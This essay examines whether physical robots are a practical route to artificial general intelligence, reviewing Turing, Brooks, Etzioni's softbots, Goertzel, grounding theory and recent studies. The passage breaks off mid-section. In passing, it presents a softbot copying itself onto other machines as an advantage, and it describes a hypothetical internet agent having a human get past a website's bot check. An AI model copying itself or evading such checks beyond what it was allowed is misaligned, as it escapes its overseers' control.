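# Are robots a practical route to artificial general intelligence?

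## What is the argument against developing general intelligence through robots?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can learn and perform about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such a system needs a body. Some hold that a machine must see, touch and move through the physical world before it can think generally, which would make robotics the natural way to develop AGI. Others reply that robots are poorly suited to this research because each experiment takes a long time, much of the effort goes into cameras and motors, and the finished machine has worse access to the world's information than an ordinary program on a server.

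That reply is a practical argument. Someone can accept that a small team with little money should leave robots alone for now and still believe that a machine would learn a great deal from having a robot body.

A system has physical embodiment if it has a robot body that senses and acts in the material world. It has virtual embodiment if it has a simulated body in a simulated world, like a character in a video game. A software agent has neither kind of body. It is a program that pursues goals by acting on real software, such as files, websites and online services. This is different from acting in a simulation, though people sometimes group the two together. A simulated kitchen represents a real kitchen and may do so inaccurately, but a file system doesn't represent anything else, so an agent that deletes a file has really deleted it.

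A build-test cycle is one round of changing a system, running it, measuring the result and deciding what to change next. Nobody has a design for AGI that they know will work, so progress depends heavily on how many rounds a team can complete. A team that finishes a cycle every hour completes about 2,000 in a working year, while one that takes a week per cycle completes about 50.

### Turing's "sure" way

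Alan Turing, the mathematician who developed much of the theory of computing, set out both sides of the argument in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. The report was not published until 1970, so many early computer scientists never saw it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks discusses what Turing wrote about bodies in the report in his 2011 essay *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*.

Turing thought that replacing every part of a man with machinery was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but he rejected it as too slow and impractical. The body would have television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and powered arms. With the techniques of the day, the computer serving as its brain would be enormous, so it would stay in place and control the moving body remotely. Even then, Turing noted, the machine would have no contact with food, sex or sport.

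Alan Turing recommended seeing how far one could get with a brain that had more or less no body. He suggested trying five fields: games such as chess and poker, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He worried that learning a language seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible", as Brooks quotes him in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991). Games and cryptography seemed safer choices because they need little contact with the outside world.

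Turing made the first version of the practical argument, although he thought the robot was the better approach in principle. His objection was to the engineering of 1948, so it could go out of date. By 1950 he had softened it and thought researchers should try both abstract games and a machine with the best sense organs money could buy. Brooks points out that by 2011 dozens of laboratories owned machines close to Turing's 1948 sketch, with cameras and wheels on the robot and the computing in a nearby rack or in the cloud. Researchers would have to measure whether experiments on such machines are still too slow.

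### Brooks's case for robots

AI researchers mostly worked without robots for the field's first three decades, and the few mobile robots they built seemed to support Turing's view. Brooks describes Shakey at the research institute SRI, the Cart at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse. All of them ran on offboard computers, which could be the most powerful available, in surroundings their builders had simplified, yet all were very slow. Brooks recalls in *A Talk by Rodney Brooks* that a typical machine would sense, compute for fifteen minutes, move a couple of feet and start again.

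Brooks blamed the robots' software, which spent most of its computing time turning sensor readings into an internal model of the room. A planner then worked out a route inside the model before the wheels turned. Brooks had published on planning and symbolic models himself in the early 1980s. In *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of the Brooks paper of the same name, Jordanous (2020) traces Brooks's change of mind to the thought that an insect flies and navigates with about a hundred thousand neurons, so it can hardly be doing elaborate symbolic mathematics.

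As an alternative, Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world by connecting the system to it through sensors and motors. Under this hypothesis, typed input and output do not provide that grounding. His slogan was that the world is its own best model, since it is always up to date and contains every detail, and a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

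His first robot, Allen, shows what this meant in practice. Its control program had three layers. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, added the forces up and moved accordingly, so that Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached and then scurry off. A second layer picked a random direction every ten seconds or so. The third looked for distant places and headed towards them. The upper layers could override the lower ones, but obstacle avoidance went on working underneath. On its first day the robot wandered among people without hitting any of them. (Brooks later recalled the program running on a tiny onboard processor, though the 1990 paper puts it on a separate Lisp machine.)

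Herbert, a later and more ambitious robot, roamed the offices at MIT and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its modules did not communicate with each other. When the can-finding module had lined the robot up with a can, the arm's modules detected that the wheels had stopped and started the arm reaching. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and the arm would retract just as if the robot had found the can itself.

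Brooks also argued from evolution. In his chronology, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish and other vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Agriculture is 19,000 years old and writing less than 5,000. Brooks concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can move about and sense its surroundings, because those abilities took so much longer to evolve. His own dates weaken this argument, since nearly three billion years passed between the first cells and the first vertebrates, and much of that time must have gone into evolving the chemistry of cells. But half a billion years of sensing and moving is still far longer than a few thousand years of writing. Brooks also considered the opposite view, that symbols were the key invention and researchers can start from them directly. He answered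 that robots built around symbols had performed worse than his.

In the 1991 paper, Brooks gave two reasons why a body is critical. The first is that only an agent with a body has fully shown that it can deal with the real world. The second is the theory that meaning needs a body, because the symbols inside a system can get their meaning only through a physical connection to the world.

He also disputed the practical complaint. With a robot, he wrote, "physical experiments can be done simply and repeatedly", and the 1990 Brooks paper adds that debugging is easy, because one can see at a glance how the machine is interacting with its surroundings. This is a fair account of his own robots, which were small and had reflexes written by hand. The whole control program of the smallest one, Squirt, fitted into 1,300 bytes. A researcher could change a rule, put the robot on the floor and know within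 minutes whether the change had worked. Brooks's experience is little evidence about systems that have to learn their behaviour from thousands of attempts.

Brooks decided early that all computing should happen on board so that his robots could run without a tether or communication link. Turing's design kept the brain at a distance from the body, so it depended on a link from the start.

Brooks believed that the approach would eventually cover all of human intelligence, and he rejected the suggestion that he secretly favoured a mixture of old and new methods. He also said that whether he was right was an empirical question.

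### Etzioni's reply

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, answered Brooks two years later in *Intelligence without Robots* (Etzioni, 1993). He granted Brooks's premise that AI should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for that research. It is unnecessary because operating systems and databases are also real environments, and an agent can inhabit them without a physical body. As for sufficiency, Etzioni complained that mobile robots draw the field towards the mechanics of perception and movement, which then mix with the central problems of AI or displace them entirely. He proposed software environments as a complement to robots.

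Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994), in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, set out the advantages at more length. Software experiments cost little and need less specialised skill, and other groups can easily obtain the program and repeat the results. Researchers also don't have to deal with noisy sensors or represent liquids and shapes. Simulated physical worlds offer many of the same advantages, but Etzioni and his co-authors argue that a simulation contains only what its author put in, while a working computer system changes in ways that nobody arranged for the agent's benefit, as users log in and out, files move, and new machines join the network.

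Their example was a softbot, short for software robot, that worked in UNIX, an operating system that people control by typing commands. Commands that change things, such as moving a file, served as the softbot's hands, and commands that only report information, such as listing the contents of a directory, served as its eyes. The softbot was named Rodney, which is also Brooks's first name. A user could tell it to watch a bulletin board for any post containing the word "bicycle", or to compress, at midnight, every file over ten megabytes that nobody had modified for a week.

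Planning programs of the time usually assumed complete and correct information about the world. No agent has that about UNIX, if only because it doesn't have the name of every file on every machine it can reach. Rodney's planner therefore marked each proposition as true, false or unknown, and its description of each command separated effects that change the world from effects that only supply information. A goal marked "satisfy" could be met by any means, while one marked "find-out" required Rodney to get a fact without changing it.

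The "find-out" label guarded against a harmful kind of mistake. A naive planner asked to find the file called core-dump may rename the user's research paper core-dump and report success. If the next step is to delete core-dump, the planner will delete the paper.

Rodney also mixed planning with action. On each round, it either carried out a step of its unfinished plan or picked an open goal and listed the ways to achieve it. When something failed, it went back to its last choice and tried another option. It could not have planned everything in advance, because finding a route through the directories of an unfamiliar machine requires looking in the first directory before choosing the second.

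Working in UNIX led a team of symbolic planning researchers to give up the complete world model, the same idea Brooks had attacked. Listing a directory when one needs to know what is in it comes close to using the world as its own best model. Although Rodney had no body, it was arguably situated by the 1991 definition, because the current state of its surroundings directly influenced what it did.

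Rodney is good evidence that software is a convenient place to study planning, but almost no evidence about whether general intelligence can develop there. University of Washington Magazine's *UW computer scientists work to make computers smarter* describes a demonstration in which Rodney looked for a person's contact details. It searched a bibliographic database, found that the person had published papers at the University of Maryland, then found an email address and, from that, a phone number. When Etzioni then asked whether it knew "anyone" in Maryland, it gave the name and number it had just found. Etzioni said that a computer hacker could do the job a little faster, but the point was not having to do it. This was useful and, for the early 1990s, impressive, but it was narrow. Etzioni and colleagues listed eight abilities that a full softbot should have, including learning and understanding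 natural language, and acknowledged that theirs had only a small subset. They had encoded more than forty commands by hand.

One of the eight abilities is still a good argument for softbots over robots. A softbot can log in to another machine, copy itself there and start running, which no robot can do. Someone who wants a hundred softbots needs a hundred computers, or time on them, but doesn't need a workshop to build them in.

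Etzioni and Brooks disagreed about whether perception and movement are central to intelligence. Etzioni called them thorny but peripheral research issues, and if he was right, researchers can save time by avoiding them without losing anything. Brooks thought they made up most of intelligence, so in his view the softbot saves effort by skipping the hard part. Neither side could settle this with its own demonstrations, because the robot Herbert could not reason about anything and the softbot Rodney could not have found a soda can.

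### Goertzel's middle position

In *Post-Embodied AI*, Goertzel (2004) called a body valuable but not necessary for AGI. Ben Goertzel was then building an AI system called Novamente, and he later helped to start the open-source project OpenCog. He divided the work into first writing a "proto-AGI", software with the structure that a general intelligence needs but without the knowledge, and then teaching it. He thought a body mattered so much for the teaching that it would be foolish to attempt an AGI without one.

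Goertzel's reasons for giving an AI a body were mostly about knowledge that people have but cannot easily write down. Cyc, a database of common-sense facts in formal logic, held well over a million entries and still fell short of what a small child knows. It distinguished 14 senses of the word "in", but Goertzel thought none of them captured the real meaning, because a person's grasp of "in" rests on thousands of remembered cases of things being inside other things. A system with a body collects such cases as it goes along. Controlling a body also gives it practice in pursuing goals, and modelling its body is practice for modelling its own mind. Human teachers also have decent intuitions about how embodied creatures learn, which they would lack with a completely bodiless system.

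Goertzel still did not recommend robots, for practical reasons. He said robot projects had a "dangerous habit" of becoming absorbed in engineering and tuning and never reaching cognition. He also thought the field concentrated too much on vision and arm movement and neglected skin, though a creature learns through touch where its body ends and the world begins. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, developed a full understanding of the world mainly through touch, and Goertzel said he would rather have a digital Helen Keller than a typical mobile robot with a camera and bump sensors. Simulated bodies were far easier to work with, though the simulated worlds of 2004 were much poorer than the real one.

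Goertzel therefore proposed combining several sources of knowledge. The system would have a body in one or more worlds, simulated at first, and would also receive perceptual data from the real world for richness. People would talk to it about everything, including what it sees and does, and would load in as much ready-made knowledge as possible, preferably in simple English. He called the result post-embodied, since the system has a body but also knows things it didn't learn through that body. His working rule was to go as far as possible with methods that need no body, and to use a body where working without one would be absurdly inefficient.

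A small example shows how the parts should help each other. Suppose someone tells the system that Ben gave Izabela the ball. To conclude that Izabela now has it, the system needs a rule: after X gives Y to Z, Z has Y. A teacher can state that rule. Ben no longer has the ball, but if he gave Izabela a cold, he may well still have it. Nobody can list all such exceptions in advance, so the system has to learn them by watching people give each other things. Because it already has the rule, it only needs to learn a correction, which is easier than discovering the whole pattern from scratch.

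Goertzel saw that the approach fails if what the system learns from language and what it learns by watching cannot correct each other. For an observation to correct a rule learned from a sentence, the system must represent both in matching forms. The match is almost guaranteed in a mind that learned everything through its body, because its understanding of language grew out of its perceptions. In a post-embodied mind, engineers have to create the match themselves.

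He had reason to worry, because Novamente was already having trouble with a milder version of the problem. Novamente stored facts from Cyc and facts from English sentences in the same internal format, but connecting them took so much logical inference that Goertzel would have preferred a version of Cyc in plain English. Matching sentences to camera images is presumably harder, since Cyc and English sentences are at least both verbal. Goertzel believed Novamente's design could match them and expected to know within a few years. At the time, the system was about half complete, and the project to give it a simulated body was a month old.

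### The argument in numbered steps

These authors had different targets. Turing wanted a feasible first project, Etzioni a good test bed for agents, and Goertzel a way to teach a machine. Their practical points nevertheless combine into one argument:

1. A general intelligence can develop without a physical body.
2. Experiments on physical robots are slow, so each build-test cycle takes a long time.
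3. Robots have poor access to computer networks and to the services on them.
4. Software agents avoid both handicaps.
5. Therefore, a project with few resources should start with software agents.

The claim that general intelligence doesn't need a body is partly philosophical, since it touches on what meaning is, but it is also open to evidence. A bodiless system that learned the full range of human intellectual tasks would settle it. If the claim is false, the argument's conclusion is seriously weakened, because no number of fast experiments will produce something that cannot exist. The conclusion could still survive, because it is about where to start. If a system needs a body only at some later stage, a poorly funded project can still begin with software and add the body then. The argument would fail if Brooks's stronger view were right, that the body has to come first and everything else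 has to be built on it.

The argument against robots depends mostly on the claim that robot experiments are slow, which one can check by counting trials per hour. If experiments on robots were nearly as quick and cheap as experiments on programs, the only remaining argument for software would be network access, which is a weak reason to choose a research programme.

The claim about networks is also empirical, and there is some reason to doubt it, because Brooks chose to cut his robots off and laboratories have since run robots from the cloud. The conclusion can survive without this claim, since a robot with a perfect connection would still have to wait for its arm to move. Of the earlier authors, Goertzel came closest to making the claim. He described a mind that draws on databases as well as a body, but he did not say that robots in particular were poorly suited to this.

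The argument compares robots with software agents, so its conclusion fails if software agents have the same handicaps. Etzioni's evidence that software agents cost less was sensible, but it came from one hand-built system whose builders had access to the machines it ran on.

The final step is a judgement about strategy, and it applies only to teams with little money. A company that can afford a hundred robots and a large software team doesn't need to choose. The step also assumes, though the numbered list doesn't state it, that what a team learns from software agents counts as progress towards general intelligence. A team could run its 2,000 cycles a year and end up with an agent that is excellent at managing files and little else. Etzioni's best answer was that any agent in any world has to plan with incomplete information, so a solution found in UNIX should be useful elsewhere. Whether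 it would be is another empirical question. Work on Rodney couldn't settle it, because the program operated only in UNIX and on the internet.

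## Does general intelligence need a physical body?

If a machine needs a body to become generally intelligent, every AGI project has to accept the slowness of robots, so that slowness is no reason to avoid them. We therefore need to assess the claim that a mind can do without a body before we count trials.

A system might need a body to be generally intelligent, to become generally intelligent, or to demonstrate its intelligence to people. If only the finished system or a demonstration requires a body, a team can add one late. Needing a body to become intelligent would be the most demanding case, because the system would have to learn through a robot, and most of the trials happen during learning.

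Brooks demands that an agent demonstrate its intelligence in the real world. His separate theory that meaning needs a body concerns what an agent needs to be intelligent or become so.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

That theory of meaning is best known from the psychologist Stevan Harnad, who asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself. Grounding is the connection between a system's symbols or words and the things they stand for.

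A symbol system, as Harnad defines it, manipulates tokens according to explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. If a programmer replaced the word "horse" everywhere in such a program with a squiggle, the program would run as before. Its users can read the output as a statement about horses, but they supply the meaning, as readers do with a book. The philosopher John Searle had made a similar point by imagining himself following a program's rules by hand and producing faultless Chinese replies without understanding them.

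Harnad's example is a person who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words to look up. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it by relying on that language and their knowledge of the world, much as codebreakers do. Harnad thinks nobody could learn Chinese as a first language this way, and that a purely symbolic program is in the same position as such a learner.

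Harnad's proposed solution starts from the senses. A system would first form "iconic" representations, which are copies of what reaches its sensory surfaces, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina. It can use these to judge how alike two horses look, but not to recognise a horse as a horse, because there are endlessly many such images and they blend into one another. To recognise a horse, it has to learn which features reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys. He calls the result a "categorical" representation, and the name "horse" attaches to it. Once some names have meaning, the system can learn others from sentences. If it recognises horses and stripes, for example, it could learn what a zebra is from a description.

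Most of this requires an eye and a way of learning categories. Harnad suggested neural networks for the learning, and the mechanism doesn't obviously require legs or hands. Even if he is right, his argument supports giving a machine sensors much more than building robots.

Philosophers disagree about whether he is right. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Harnad's proposal fails to solve his own problem and doesn't help with the version that arises for language models, which represent words as long lists of numbers. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, defends the possibility of "pure thinkers", beings that think without any senses. Their thoughts would get their content from the inferences that connect them, and could still be true or false. He accepts that some philosophers will deny that such beings think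 at all, because they hold that meaning depends on a link to one's surroundings. Not all psychologists who study grounding tie it to the body. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* lists regularities of the environment, such as the downward pull of gravity, among the things that can ground a concept.

Harnad still maintains that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding. In *Language writ large*, a more recent article built around a dialogue with ChatGPT, he looks for the source of their apparent coherence in constraints that language itself has at large scale. But if an ungrounded system can perform that well, grounding may be necessary for understanding but unnecessary for many of the tasks by which people would recognise AGI. That possibility makes his position harder to use as an argument against software. Defining AGI by what a system can learn and do leaves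 open whether the system really understands.

### The recent case for a body

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, claim that AGI needs a body both to exist and to convince anyone, partly because even abstract planning depends on physical facts. For example, a robot can take a route only if the ceiling is high enough and the floor can carry the load, so a route that works for a child-sized robot may not work for a truck-sized one.

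Their other main reason is that a sentence is someone's interpretation of reality and leaves most of it out. Their example is the question "can I eat this banana, and why?" They argue that any explanation of ripeness ultimately rests on people having eaten similarly coloured bananas without harm. This is true, but the person answering need not be one of them. Almost everyone who knows that death caps are poisonous learned it without eating one. Such knowledge has to start with someone's bodily experience, but Tan and Jaiswal don't show that a machine needs to have that experience itself.

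They also consider the objection that AGI is about learning, planning and reasoning, and that moving a body is a problem for robotics. They answer that the same logic would justify removing vision and then language, until only abstract planning remained, and that decades of symbolic AI showed how badly that oversimplifies. The dispute is partly over how to define AGI. An AGI needs a body by definition if it must do everything people do, including physical chores such as laundry. If the term covers the range of intellectual tasks, an AGI has to be able to plan a warehouse but doesn't have to lift the boxes.

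They point out that there is no agreed test for demonstrating AGI, so whether a system qualifies will be a matter of opinion among experts. They predict that most discerning researchers won't be fully convinced until the system has controlled a robot through long, live, uncontrolled interactions. They offer no survey to support this, though they may well be right. They value the real world because it is unpredictable, changes in real time and never repeats itself exactly. Much of that is also true of the internet, as Etzioni argued about UNIX, although the internet lacks gravity and friction.

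Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, object mainly that developers train language models on a fixed collection of text, and that the models don't revise what they know through experience afterwards. The paper's best-known evidence is a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein with pairs of kittens on a carousel. In each pair, one kitten controlled the movement and the other was a passenger, so both saw the same things, but only the active kitten developed normal vision.

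But both kittens had bodies. They differed in whether their own actions changed what they saw, and a software agent that decides which file to open has that kind of control too. Paolo and his co-authors would probably agree, because they count anything as embodied if it perceives its environment, acts on it and learns from it. Their example is an intelligent router that adapts to the traffic in a telecommunications network. They also expect future personal assistants built on language models to be embodied agents "within a symbolic realm". Under this definition, embodied AI doesn't require robots.

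In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Their definition of embodiment is stricter than the one that counts a router as embodied. It requires an agent to have a body with physical constraints, interact with the physics of its world and keep an identity over time. The agent can be simulated, so a virtual octopus would count, though a program that manages files presumably would not.

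The same report says that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and suggests that a body may be the key to "actual" general intelligence. But it gives no test for telling the two apart. If a bodiless system could perform every intellectual task that people can, a defender of the hypothesis could still call its intelligence simulated, and no experiment would then count against the hypothesis.

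In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) ask what symphonies and complex scientific theories require besides language. They name invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, and think chatbots currently lack a body and, apparently, awareness. The list accurately describes human composers, who have all had bodies, but it is harder to infer from this that a machine would need one.

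Papers arguing for embodiment since 2023 make a weaker claim than their titles suggest. Tan and Jaiswal, Paolo and colleagues, and Fellous and colleagues all accept a body in a virtual or simulated world, so none of them says a machine must learn through a physical robot. Tan and Jaiswal do require a physical robot for demonstrating general intelligence.

### Grounding without a body

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) makes the most explicit argument that intelligence does not need a body. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment narrowly, as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as what gives symbols consistent values that depend on things outside the symbols. They draw four properties from five established definitions of intelligence: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causality and learning from experience. They think these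 properties together would satisfy all five definitions, and they then ask whether each property requires a body.

A motivated agent has to rank some states of the world above others. A system that only predicts the next symbol has no such ranking, so it must get one from outside, and motivation therefore requires grounding. People can provide that ranking by rating a chatbot's answers. Some biologists and philosophers hold that real motivation grows out of an organism's struggle to stay alive. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just a hard, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and that a hard enough goal in a rich enough digital environment would work just as well.

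In their view, prediction doesn't even require grounding, because language models predict text extremely well from statistics alone. To understand causes, an agent has to act and observe what changes, but its environment can be digital as long as it follows consistent rules. Learning from experience combines a ranking of states with a method for reaching the better ones. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, has provided such a method in chess and Go. The four properties together make up intelligence, and none of them requires a body, so intelligence doesn't require one.

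The steps are clear, but the examples come from different machines. A Go program that learns from experience cannot hold a conversation, and a language model that has only read text has never acted on anything. Showing that each property can exist without a body doesn't show that one bodiless system can have all four at a human level. Ma and Narayanan fill this gap with a thought experiment about a language model that lives on the internet and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and data processing, keeps track of what pays best, and asks a cooperative human, who contributes no ideas, to transfer money or get past a website's bot check. This scenario sounds less hypothetical today than it once would have, although the agent still needs a person for some tasks.

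A more serious difficulty is how Ma and Narayanan treat physical intuition, the everyday sense of how objects behave. They define intelligence as mastery over one's own environment, so an agent in a digital environment can do without physical intuition. An AGI would need it, because the intellectual tasks people perform include working out whether a sofa will go round the bend in a staircase and why a bridge has cracked. For AGI, Ma and Narayanan therefore have to fall back on the claim that a system can learn physics from images and sound. They cite programs that learned concepts such as gravity purely from visual input, but they concede that this is extremely inefficient and that bodily experience may be the only tractable way to learn them.

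They also concede that they expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodiment, because a complex and consistent simulated environment is so hard to create. This seems to support the practical case for robots, which is about which route works first, but the difficulty applies only to environments that somebody has to build. The agent they imagine works on the internet, which already exists.

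### What language models know about smell and movement

If a body contributes knowledge that text cannot, language models should do worst on that knowledge. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 4,442 English words.

They used two existing collections of human ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. Seven of the scales had no direct link to the senses, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. Six asked how strongly people experience the thing through a particular sense, including smell and inner bodily sensation, and five asked about actions with particular parts of the body. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rated the same words under nearly the same instructions. (When the researchers asked about the models' own experience, the models replied that they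 had no body, so the question became how far human beings experience the thing.)

The benchmark was how well one person agreed with another. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the researchers found no credible evidence that a model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with each other.

| Kind of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not tied to the senses | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
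| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The decline down the table is what someone who thinks general intelligence needs a body would predict. GPT-4's results fit that prediction less well, because it was the only model to succeed on any of the sensory and motor scales. Although GPT-4 had no hands, its ratings for touch, vision, and hand and arm actions were closer to those of individual people than people's ratings were to each other.

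However, GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text. Xu and colleagues found that it improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely related to vision, and the strength of that relation explained about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. The figure was 26 per cent for Gemini, which had also trained on images, and the text-only PaLM. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that images caused the improvement. If they did, they closed part of the gap without a robot.

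The GPT models in the study date from mid-2023. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports a related test of 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales. Larger models did better, and the best reached an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and the estimated ceiling for people was 0.87.

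The same researchers also gave the models a more open-ended task, asking for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor content, feelings and inner states, social content, and mere verbal association, then compared the mixture for each word with that of human volunteers. No model scored above 0.38 on this comparison, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. A second experiment with different words and categories gave nearly the same result. The models could rate how strongly a word relates to emotion when asked, but their own lists didn't bring up emotion where a person's would.

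This gap is large, and text training probably explains part of it, but it is poor evidence for using robots. Overall, the models produced roughly the human proportion of sensory and motor properties, though often for different words. They fell clearly short on feelings and inner states, which a camera and a gripper would not supply. Models that had not yet had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant were also somewhat closer to people, so some of the difference comes from that training. A mind can also make different associations from a human one without being less able.

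Further training can improve a model's ratings of words, and it is much cheaper than giving the model a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on human ratings of words. They then measured whether words close together in people's sensory and motor ratings were also close together in the model's. For English words, the agreement rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.577, so the model had learned more than a list of words. But when the researchers trained it on questions and answers instead of ratings, its ratings barely improved. The model had learned a pattern second-hand from human judgements, and that pattern did not carry over well from one kind of task to another.

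### Children who cannot walk and people who cannot see

People who grow up with very little movement or without sight provide a different kind of test. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles degenerate. Children with type 1, the most severe of the common forms, never sit without help. Children with type 2 cannot crawl or walk, but most learn to sit at the normal age, according to *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition*. Children with type 3 learn to walk.

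The systematic review *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* includes a 2002 study in which von Gontard and colleagues gave standard intelligence tests to 96 patients aged 6 to 18, and compared the patients with 45 unaffected siblings and 59 other healthy children. The patients had normal intelligence, and the adolescent patients scored higher than the healthy group, perhaps because they had learned to compensate for their physical limits. Intelligence did not differ between types 1, 2 and 3 of the disease.

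Only 18 of the 96 had type 1, and some of those were borderline cases. The original sample had 261 patients, of whom 128 had died, mostly from type 1. The study therefore provides the least evidence about the children who had moved least. Later work is mixed. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* describes two children with type 1 who had cognitive impairments, but notes that children with the disease are often reported to have above-average ability. In adults, *Executive function is inversely correlated with physical function* found that weaker patients did better on the mental skills used in planning and self-control. *Beyond Gross Motor Function* links fine hand skills with cognitive development in treated children with type 1. However, a severe form of the disease might affect the brain as well as the hands, so this link doesn't show that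 using the hands aids cognitive development.

The 2002 result is evidence against the idea that every learner must crawl, walk and handle things freely to reason normally. It is much weaker evidence about a mind with no body. These children see, hear, feel and talk, and can ask an adult to bring them a toy. They also have human brains, which evolved in animals that moved. A new neural network inherits no such brain, although learning from text written by people with bodies may give it some of the same start.

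Blind people's knowledge of colour has similar limits as evidence. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which people born with little or no sight represented colour concepts much as sighted people do. They must have learned much of this from what other people say. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the word-rating study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) also say that people can acquire new concepts from language alone. But a blind child who learns the word "red" already knows what heat, blood and apples are from touch, taste and conversation. In Harnad's terms, the child is learning Chinese as a second language, while a model trained only on text would have to learn it as a first language. That is harder, so the evidence from blind people doesn't settle whether a model can do it.

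### From every known intelligence to every possible one

Paolo et al. and Fellous et al. both appeal to the fact that every known intelligence has a body. Ma and Narayanan reply that this does not show that intelligence requires one. Every known intelligence is also made of living cells, but few people in AI conclude that intelligence requires living cells.

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) notes that humans are the only general intelligence available for study, so researchers need a way to separate what any such system must have from what humans merely happen to have. He counts a feature as necessary only if a system without it would fail across a substantial class of domains, and he includes grounding among the necessary features. To include a physical body as well, one would have to name intellectual tasks that a system without a body could never learn. Physical intuition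 is the best candidate, but a body may only make it easier to learn.

To support the view that general intelligence needs a body, Fellous and colleagues point to octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees as well as people. The octopus is a very distant relative of the other three, so these arguably provide more than one independent example. The workshop report also proposes a mechanism. An agent that acts on a complex world and feels the consequences receives meaningful rewards and punishments, from which it can build up flexible behaviour. This mechanism makes the case stronger than the examples alone would.

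This reply has two weaknesses. First, to include animals, Fellous and colleagues broaden intelligence to adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce, which comes close to requiring a body by definition. Second, the mechanism depends on feedback, which an agent can get from a file system. Studying evolved organisms can't settle whether the body or the feedback matters, because nothing without a body can evolve by natural selection. Software agents offer the first chance to observe feedback without a body.

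Supporters of robots can still argue that building them is prudent because bodies are the only route known to have worked. But that route used animals with skin, hunger and years of uninterrupted experience, and a camera on a wheeled base is a poor copy of an animal. Supporters can fairly claim that bodies make learning efficient. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3, whereas a child learns how cups and water behave within a few years. Unlike a robot's practice, though, a child's is free, continues all day and doesn't require anyone to reset the kitchen after each attempt.

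## How slow are experiments on physical robots?

One attempt at a simple task on a laboratory bench takes about two minutes, including the time to put everything back. Brooks needed only a few attempts to test a hand-written reflex, but a team whose robot learns its behaviour may need hundreds to tell whether a new version is better than the old one.

A trial is one attempt by a robot or agent at a task, from start to success, failure or time-out. A policy is the learned or written rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a full evaluation of OpenVLA, an open-source policy for robot arms, took more than 2,500 trials and more than 100 hours of human labour, or roughly 2.4 minutes of labour per trial. At a Shanghai forum in July 2026, the company Dyna Robotics described a robot that folded napkins at a similar pace,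 finishing over 800 in 24 hours without help, according to Dong Jing's 2026 report for Wallstreetcn.

### One round, step by step

Researchers at Toyota Research Institute described the whole experimental cycle in unusual detail in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025). They compared policies that had first learned many tasks with policies trained on a single task. The robots were pairs of arms at a table, and the tasks ranged from putting a kiwi fruit in the middle of the table to coring and slicing an apple.

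A round starts with a change. If the change is to the software, someone edits the code or the training data and trains a new policy. Faster computers shorten this step, and so do programs that write code.

The next step is calibration, which means measuring exactly where the cameras and arms are. The Toyota team did this every week. If someone knocks a camera slightly out of place, every picture the policy receives changes, and a good policy may seem to have got worse.

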